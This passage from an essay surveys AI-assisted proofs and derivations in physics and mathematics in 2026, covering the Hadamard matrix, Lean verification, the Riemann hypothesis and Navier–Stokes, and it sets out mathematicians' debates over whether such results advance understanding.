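Language models are also less opaque than feared, because they produce derivations that people can read. The gluon team checked their proof by hand in a week. The AI-led proof in Craig's paper soon prompted Witten to find a more general route that makes it easier to see why the construction works.

### Why a correct derivation does not settle a theory

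A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a physical theory can be free of contradictions and still describe some other universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as an example. The theory accounted for an unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit with nothing adjusted to fit, but astronomers already knew that number. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers didn't know whether that was right until they tested it during an eclipse in 1919.

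Five days after that essay appeared, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Applying the usual quantum methods to gravity produces infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran divides spacetime into regions bounded by the paths of light rays. He first solves some of Einstein's equations on these boundaries, then applies quantum rules to what remains. He gets a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one.

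Several of the calculations and proofs came from months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. The exchanges used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, while Schwartz's project used 36 million. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran sees it as the scientist's job to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge what is relevant.

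Other physicists were mostly unimpressed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects their reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the paper solved none of the serious problems and that Claude had found more than ten faults in it. Woit, who had taken Craig's paper seriously, dismissed this one as worthless and called it a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by the amount of work in it, which would once have taken years.

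*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) cites a critic with a more specific objection. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says Chandrasekaran adopts this requirement as an axiom and never shows that a consistent theory can satisfy all his axioms together. If the critic is right, the proposal has a gap that can be identified without an experiment.

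Even if every step is correct, recovering known results can't show that nature follows Chandrasekaran's theory rather than a rival such as string theory. He recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, but any serious candidate has to do that. He also recovers the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, which says that a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. That formula is itself a theoretical result, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. To decide between the theories, physicists need a prediction on which they differ and an experiment able to test it. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist whom Rzeczpospolita quotes, found no testable hypotheses in the paper.

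Craig's task was closer to mathematics, because experiments had already confirmed the theory he was trying to define. He warns that a formal proof in Lean doesn't settle a question in physics, because the proof can start from the wrong definitions. It is also still unknown whether his lattice version leads to a well-defined theory as the spacing shrinks to zero. Schwartz's calculation is the easiest of the four to test experimentally. Physicists have already measured the C-parameter precisely, and a follow-up project is comparing his predictions with data, although relatively few collisions fall near the value of 3/4 that he set out to explain.

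## Open mathematical problems solved with AI

The strongest evidence for the transition view comes from mathematics because a proof, unlike a theory in physics, needs no experiment. Anyone can check the steps, and if each one follows from those before it, the theorem is true. Mathematicians also stated many of the famous problems decades before language models existed, so no AI company could have worded them to suit its product.

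### A grid of plus and minus signs

In August 2026 Alpöge posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X, written as a block of plus and minus signs. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

Cook (2026), in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*, explains how to build larger grids from smaller ones. Start with the grid of order 2, whose rows are + + and + −. Put copies of it in three corners of a grid twice the size, and a copy with every sign reversed in the bottom right corner:

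```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

This grid has six pairs of rows, and all of them cancel:

| Rows | Sum of the products |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

Doubling produces only orders that are powers of two. Any order above 2 must be a multiple of 4. The proof starts by reversing the signs of whole columns until the first row is all plus, which does not affect the cancelling. The second and third rows must then cancel with the first row and with each other, which happens only if the four combinations of their signs (++, +−, −+ and −−) each fill exactly a quarter of the columns.

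The Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. For years, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one. Researchers at IPM, an Iranian institute, had settled the previous case, 428, by running sixteen PCs for 12 hours, according to the institute's *Hadamard matrix of order 428 found*.

Checking Alpöge's grid means testing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications, little work for a computer. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes running the check on a phone with about 20 lines of AI-written code. Finding the grid is much harder. It has 446,224 entries, so the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits. Mathematicians narrow the search by looking for grids with a pattern, such as those built from four rows of 167 signs. Even that leaves 2^668 possibilities, which is a 202-digit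 number and too many for any computer to try.

Alpöge and his collaborators, who included Claude, also filled every other gap below 2000. The conjecture is still open, because it covers infinitely many orders. Nechita was delighted by the result but thought one complaint was fair: Alpöge had not explained how they found the grid, and other mathematicians can learn almost nothing from the signs alone.

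### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems need a long proof rather than a single example that anyone can check, and a human referee can miss a gap in a long proof. The Lean software makes checking such proofs mechanical. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct.

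The user first writes the theorem in Lean's language, and Lean displays it as a goal. The user then applies tactics, each of which replaces a goal with simpler ones, until no goals are left. One of de Moura's demonstrations proves that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The proof splits this goal into two cases, one where the first list is empty and one where it has one more item than a list that already obeys the rule. Simplifying finishes both. If the user tries to prove that the list 1, 2, 3 is its own reverse, simplifying turns the goal into "False", and Lean rejects the proof.

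The tactics produce a full record of elementary steps, which a small program called the kernel then checks, so it does not matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the tactics. For that reason, the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a natural fit for AI. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages, so a bug in one is likely to make its results differ from those of the others.

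No kernel can tell whether the formal statement says what people meant. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers s equals the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s. The hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, except for a known family at the negative even numbers. If it is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. But a careless formalisation might cover only the values of s for which the sum converges. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but mathematicians would learn nothing about the primes from that proof.

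Alpöge's proof avoids this trap because other people had already written the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version.

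Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the proof and confirmed that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The day after Alpöge released his files, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

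CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some proofs OpenAI had published in Lean recently turned out to have flaws, such as a statement that does not match the problem or a non-standard assumption.

Until recently, translating a major theorem into Lean took a team of volunteers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, working largely by itself for 11 days. Fortnow remarked that this drew little attention.

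### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of its six problems. As a result, computer scientist Scott Aaronson won $100 from AI expert Ernest Davis, who had bet that no AI would reach that level by 4 December 2026.

In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor complained that chatbots' proofs were usually right on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". In their research, mathematicians mostly got help with small lemmas, which are intermediate results used in larger proofs. Around the end of the year, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt said GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. He believed this was the first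 time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

**The unit distance conjecture (May 2026).** Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this. It used number theory to build high-dimensional lattices and projected them onto the plane, which gave more pairs than the conjecture allows.

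Humans contributed little to the result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that the necessary ideas were already in the literature but that combining them took ingenuity. In Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности*, Samuel Mansfield of the University of Manchester says that mathematicians had barely considered that Erdős might be wrong, and that few geometers knew enough number theory to find the counterexample. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result that excited him for its own sake.

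**The Jacobian conjecture (July).** A polynomial map turns a set of numbers into another set using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a map of three variables that proves him wrong. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

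- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can check this by hand. Fortune (2026) reported that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the question. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told New Scientist that trying every possibility would not have worked, so some human insight must have gone into the search. He was guessing, since according to CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek* (2026), Alpöge had not published his prompts. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

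**Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September).** OpenAI's agents proved that a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The company began on 1 September by assigning some groups of agents to prove that this blow-up happens and others to prove that it cannot. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. They first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and finished after 88 hours. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, according to the Portuguese-language article *Navier-Stokes*. The work reportedly cost $15 million, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

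**Navier–Stokes without a force (20 November).** Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University relied heavily on AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an external force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says this would have been huge news if Alpöge had not released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

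**The Riemann hypothesis (20 November).** Alpöge had worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then did the crucial mathematics at the end, working out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also reports that Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

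Claude's write-up is more than 250,000 pages long, and the Lean proof has 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that a version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days later and that computer checks confirmed it too.

The result surprised even people who follow AI closely. In October Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. His estimate was off by 24 years, which is some evidence for the claim that the future has become harder to predict, although it is only one forecast. The one warning sign came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important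 problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If it is correct, AI was not necessary to prove the hypothesis, although Claude did prove it.

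**VP ≠ VNP (23 November).** The determinant of a 2 by 2 grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, and for a 13 by 13 grid each formula has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a fast way to calculate the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent, which differs only in its signs, has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic and OpenAI released independent proofs of his conjecture. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, and the company lists the model as the author.

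Valiant's problem is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Hadamard grid helps illustrate why most researchers expect the answer to be no.

**Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture (24 November).** Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as how to share out limited supplies, under many simple constraints. The constraints form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, with the best plan at one of its corners. The usual tool, the simplex method, moves along edges from corner to corner. It has always run fast in practice, but theorists wanted a guarantee of speed (Quanta Magazine, 2025). OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps is always manageable, however many digits the numbers in the problem have. The AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture,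 which held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners. The new algorithm therefore can't just move along edges from an arbitrary corner. Sophie Huiberts of the French research agency CNRS calls these the two big open problems in optimization.

On 4 December, the last day of Davis's bet, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. UA.News' *OpenAI twierdzi, że obaliło gładką hipotezę Poincarégo* reports that, according to the company, the model built infinitely many spaces that have the shape of a four-dimensional sphere but cannot be smoothly matched to one another. Specialists have only begun to study the details.

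### Failed attempts and earlier ideas

AI now does work that used to require researchers, at least in settling questions that mathematicians have already stated. Computers or outside mathematicians have confirmed most of the proofs, many of which specialists had sought for decades. A model that can test its own attempts can fail many times and still find a correct answer. It is less clear how far this success carries over to the rest of science, where no program can reject every wrong answer.

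A list of solved problems also gives no success rate. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. That number is remarkable, but it would be more impressive if the models had tried 400 problems than if they had tried 40,000.

The First Proof test gives a better idea of the success rate because mathematicians chose its ten research problems in advance, so failures were counted too. The problems were new, so a model could not simply look up the answers. Seven of the ten received at least one passing grade. Since a problem needed only one pass, this does not mean that a given attempt has a 70% chance of success. The score is still far higher than the professor who tested chatbots in 2025 would have expected.

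Microsoft researchers made a more direct comparison when they proved the KLS conjecture in October. According to the conjecture, the best flat cut through a convex body (one with no dents) is nearly as good as the best cut of any shape, however many dimensions the body has. The researchers and their AI agents went through more than 100 approaches. The agents found a promising criterion, and the researchers noticed that applying it repeatedly would improve the estimate each time. Runs without people failed with a similar amount of computing, according to *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026). This is good evidence that human judgement still mattered in October, at least for that problem and those agents.

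The companies also choose which problems to work on, and they have good reason to pick ones that look close to being solved. In September a reader of Fortnow's blog argued that Navier–Stokes had been such a problem, because people had already found a promising approach, while nobody had found one for P versus NP. Fortnow agreed that P versus NP would need something surprising, since the usual tools won't work. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP have weakened this argument. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that, after those proofs, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

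It is often hard to tell how much of an AI proof is new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom complained in The Decoder that such proofs frequently use strategies from the literature without citing them. He was discussing an OpenAI model's solution to a 50-year-old problem, and doubted that the model had found the solution by itself, since it starts by looking up every related paper. Borrowing does not disqualify a proof, because human mathematicians also build on each other's work, but without citations readers can't see which step is original.

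The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about a more serious kind of borrowing. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been developing the Spanish mathematicians' approach with the help of AI, including OpenAI's models. On 8 September Buckmaster posted their proofs of blow-up for related equations, and OpenAI announced its own result hours later. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says nothing he typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could have influenced its model. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

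On either account, the agents wrote the proof. The dispute is over how much knowing where to look helped them. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that, after seeing Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, Tao wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes, and that enough computing power and AI might do it. OpenAI had agents work on both possible answers, which suggests that it had not simply told them all what to prove. But if it chose the problem because it had heard that this approach looked promising, the 88 hours leave out an important part of the work that people did.

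## What mathematicians make of AI proofs

In September 2024 Terence Tao tried o1, then OpenAI's newest model, and compared working with it to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement might bring it to the level of a competent one. Two years later, few mathematicians deny that AI can solve important problems. Mathematicians disagree about what the solutions are worth, and several, including Tao, have changed their minds.

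In April 2026 Tao was still the best-known advocate of AI in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he compared the effort to workers with a shovel and a pickaxe who can bore a tunnel together. In May he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. By July he was more worried, and at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia he argued that mathematicians had to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values, according to Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a New Scientist article from that summer in which he warned that mathematicians faced their greatest danger in over a century.

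Tao's tone hardened after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that he had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that in a lecture on 9 October he called any further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* adds that he compared the proof to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren.

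Tao's worries grew throughout this period as his opinion of the models' abilities rose, so his criticism did not come from disappointment with them.

### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026 mathematicians could still doubt much of what the AI companies claimed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June, grew out of a workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands. More than 150 professors backed it at the start, and over 3,000 people had signed it by July. According to Leiden University (2026), the declaration calls on mathematicians to agree on rules for using AI rather than ban it. It also calls for people to keep the credit and responsibility for results, and warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the field's understanding.

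They advised governments "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do (quoted in The Next Web). Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author, says in Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the AI laboratories are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investors.

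This warning about AI's ability in mathematics was soon out of date. Within six months AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in the subject. But the paper also objected that companies misleadingly present success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning, and that objection has held up better. In November, Alexandr Wang took the proof as evidence of general reasoning.

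Peter Scholze, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, endorsed the declaration with a personal statement. He thinks through his mathematical ideas without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. On the University of Edinburgh website, he compares ideas to children, who have to grow over many years and whose education he would not leave to AI. He could sensibly keep to this choice even if AI became better at mathematics than he is.

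Others want mathematicians to go beyond personal decisions about using AI. Silicon Reckoner reports in *News, rumors, gossip* that the mathematician Max Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wants mathematicians to stop asking language models to prove new theorems, at least for a time.

### The Fields medallists' argument

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Scholze and Tao were among them. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September. Its argument comes down to three premises:

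1. AI can now solve major open problems.
2. Solving problems is a proxy for the real goal, which is human understanding.
3. AI companies that pursue the proxy as a benchmark damage the goal.

A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes along with what they want, and a benchmark is a test companies use to compare their models.

The medallists fully concede the first premise. In August, Schneier could still argue in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The medallists wrote in September that language models could solve major problems in many fields, and the November results proved them right. They dispute only the claim that solving many problems amounts to progress.

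**Solutions as evidence of new ideas.** Until recently, nobody could solve a famous old problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. The medallists say that mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook, and that a few of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. AI weakens the connection between solutions and ideas because it can produce a solution before anyone understands it. Alpöge's Hadamard grid of order 668, which he posted as bare plus and minus signs, is an extreme case.

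Still, people can come to understand a solution afterwards. Gowers, a Fields medallist, credits mathematicians with "a wonderful job" of explaining the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand the Riemann hypothesis proof, which others have greatly shortened. Tao may have spoken too soon when he said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. They may learn a good deal, but they will have to do the work of understanding after the problem is solved instead of before.

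M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians rewarded results as a proxy for understanding long before AI companies did. He agrees completely that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities judge researchers by their lists of publications and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

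In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that he considers his second-best result, though its proof takes only a few pages. The value lay in the preliminaries, where he replaced the assumptions of an existing theory with slightly more general ones. Working this out in full would have meant rewriting a dozen or so classical papers, which was easy for anyone who saw the point, and he never submitted the work to a journal. A profession that ranks results by how hard they are to prove would undervalue a theorem like this.

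The medallists could still be right despite these complaints, because a profession can have the right goal and reward the wrong thing. But the complaints mean that companies copied their standard of success from mathematicians.

**Damage to the goal.** This part of the argument is the least certain because most of the predicted harm has not happened yet. The medallists object that companies rush to announce solutions without proper explanations or citations, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They fear that an AI's idea will never fully develop unless mathematicians are willing to work on it. There is already some evidence of haste. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* reports that OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics in October and has retracted some because of mistakes.

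Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts an example from Tao. A young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before the companies "contaminated" the problem. If she had been a few weeks slower, she might have lost her reason to finish the proof.

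Defector describes a slower kind of damage. Good conjectures are in limited supply, and mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with the old ones, which gives them a sense of what to ask next. If AI settles the old conjectures without that struggle, there may be nobody who can propose good new ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI will not learn to propose them.

On the other side, Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* doubts that extra knowledge can leave humanity worse off. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compares such knowledge to being airdropped onto the top of Mount Everest, which does not make anyone a climber. That is true, but an airdrop doesn't stop others from climbing, so the comparison shows harm only if climbers lose interest once someone has reached the top another way.

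Some people would still work on a problem that had already been solved, and others would not. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, starting with a case that Euler had settled over 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a rule about the differences between successive powers, and the attempt later helped him understand the subject better. A problem can therefore teach people a great deal after someone has solved it. A child who doesn't know that a problem has been solved will try it anyway, but a professional deciding whether to spend five years on it usually wants to be first.

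The medallists take too narrow a view in blaming companies that use mathematics as a benchmark. Gowers has twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, solve in one attempt a problem he had thought hard about. His collaborators entered the prompts with his approval. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Companies could reduce the harm by explaining their proofs, citing earlier work and leaving young researchers' problems alone, but most of the disruption would come from selling such a model, even if no company raced to prove a famous theorem.

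### Replies from Gowers and Nguyen

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis but disagrees about the goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and see understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. He thinks the field has benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

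This objection is right that the second premise doesn't describe all mathematicians, but it also implies that the crisis is worse for some of them. If the goal is understanding, AI has taken over a proxy for it, and people can find another proxy. But a mathematician who loves being the first to solve hard problems may lose the goal itself.

In July, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers described his fear that mathematical culture could die out. He imagined a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He thought AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger, but almost nobody would be able to use it.

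To prevent this, he would change who gets the credit. Suppose one person has a language model solve an important problem in a single attempt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. He thinks the second person should get most of the credit. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, similarly proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded proofs of open problems.

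Gowers also sees a weakness in this plan, because whenever someone suggests a role for people, he asks why AI could not fill it too. A future model might chat briefly with a reader about their tastes and background, then write the ideal textbook for that reader. Explanation would then fail as a measure of human understanding, as proof already has, because AI could produce it too. These proposals may therefore only work temporarily, but they would still be worth adopting because mathematicians need some way to judge one another's work in the meantime.

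His views carry some weight because he has reasons to be biased in either direction. He has contacts at OpenAI and gets early access to some of its models, but the company has never paid him. For years his group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models overtook that approach, which removed one of the group's main motivations.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the medallists' argument more completely. In his reply, which Proofs and Prompts published beside Doğan's, he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed, from geometric construction to calculation with symbols, and then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups,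 which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so to him a machine-generated proof that a computer has checked is another addition to their tools.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians have never required one another to understand everything. But people wrote the classification, so each part was once understood by somebody. An AI proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood, and his history contains no clear large-scale precedent for that.

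He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge that satellite navigation has made trivial, and nobody misses the old skill. But sailors wanted to know where they were and didn't care how they found out. The comparison works for an engineer who needs a theorem to be true, but it doesn't address the medallists' view that the answer was never the main thing mathematicians wanted.

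### Mathematicians who expect a break with the past

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal at the July congress and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". This claim covers more than proving theorems, since mathematicians also invent definitions, build theories and choose what to study. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

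Tsimerman has acted on his forecast: he has stopped taking graduate students and does less of the research he loves. These sacrifices suggest that he believes it, though anyone joining an AI company might have reason to talk up its prospects. He is at the problem-solving end of Gowers's spectrum. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he says of research, and he doubts that people like him will want to carry on once machines always win.

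Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside him, expects AI to help mathematicians without replacing them. He thinks people will come up with new theories and AI will fill in the technical details, and that people will count more of the work as technical detail as AI improves. Seven weeks later Deng signed the medallists' statement, so a mathematician can be optimistic about AI in mathematics and still object to how companies use it.

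Jordan Ellenberg made Deng's argument in a 2014 book. Mathematicians had stayed just ahead of computers, he wrote, "like action heroes outracing a fireball", and if machines took over today's research, people would reclassify it as computation. Tsimerman draws the opposite lesson from the same history. People said that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, then that it could win contests but would never do research, and now some say it will never build theories. Both men describe machines taking over more of mathematics, but they disagree about whether there will always be some that only people can do. The history so far can't settle this, because it would look the same even if that work were about to run out.

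In the Nautilus essay, a mathematician of 45 years thinks there is still room for human mathematicians. He or she gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask the right questions, which the mathematician believes today's AI could not have done alone. That is a reasonable opinion about one case, but nobody has tested it.

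Daniel Litt, whom Gowers calls one of the wisest commentators on mathematics and AI, has moved his forecasts earlier. In March 2025 he bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers by itself as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In January 2026, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, he still thought the models could solve problems at about the level of a contest. In February he wrote that he expected to lose the bet. Three months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

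Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, previously argued against a predicted revolution in mathematics but now describes a paradigm shift, a change in the field's basic assumptions and methods. Sciences have gone through many such shifts without runaway progress, so someone can agree with Häggström and still hold that the singularity has not begun.

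### Which of these views bear on a singularity

The medallists, Scholze, Gowers and Nguyen are mainly arguing about what mathematics is for. They would still disagree if AI stopped improving tomorrow or if it were improving itself at a runaway pace. Nguyen comes closest to taking a side, because he applies the incremental view to mathematics, calling AI "another chapter" in a long progression.

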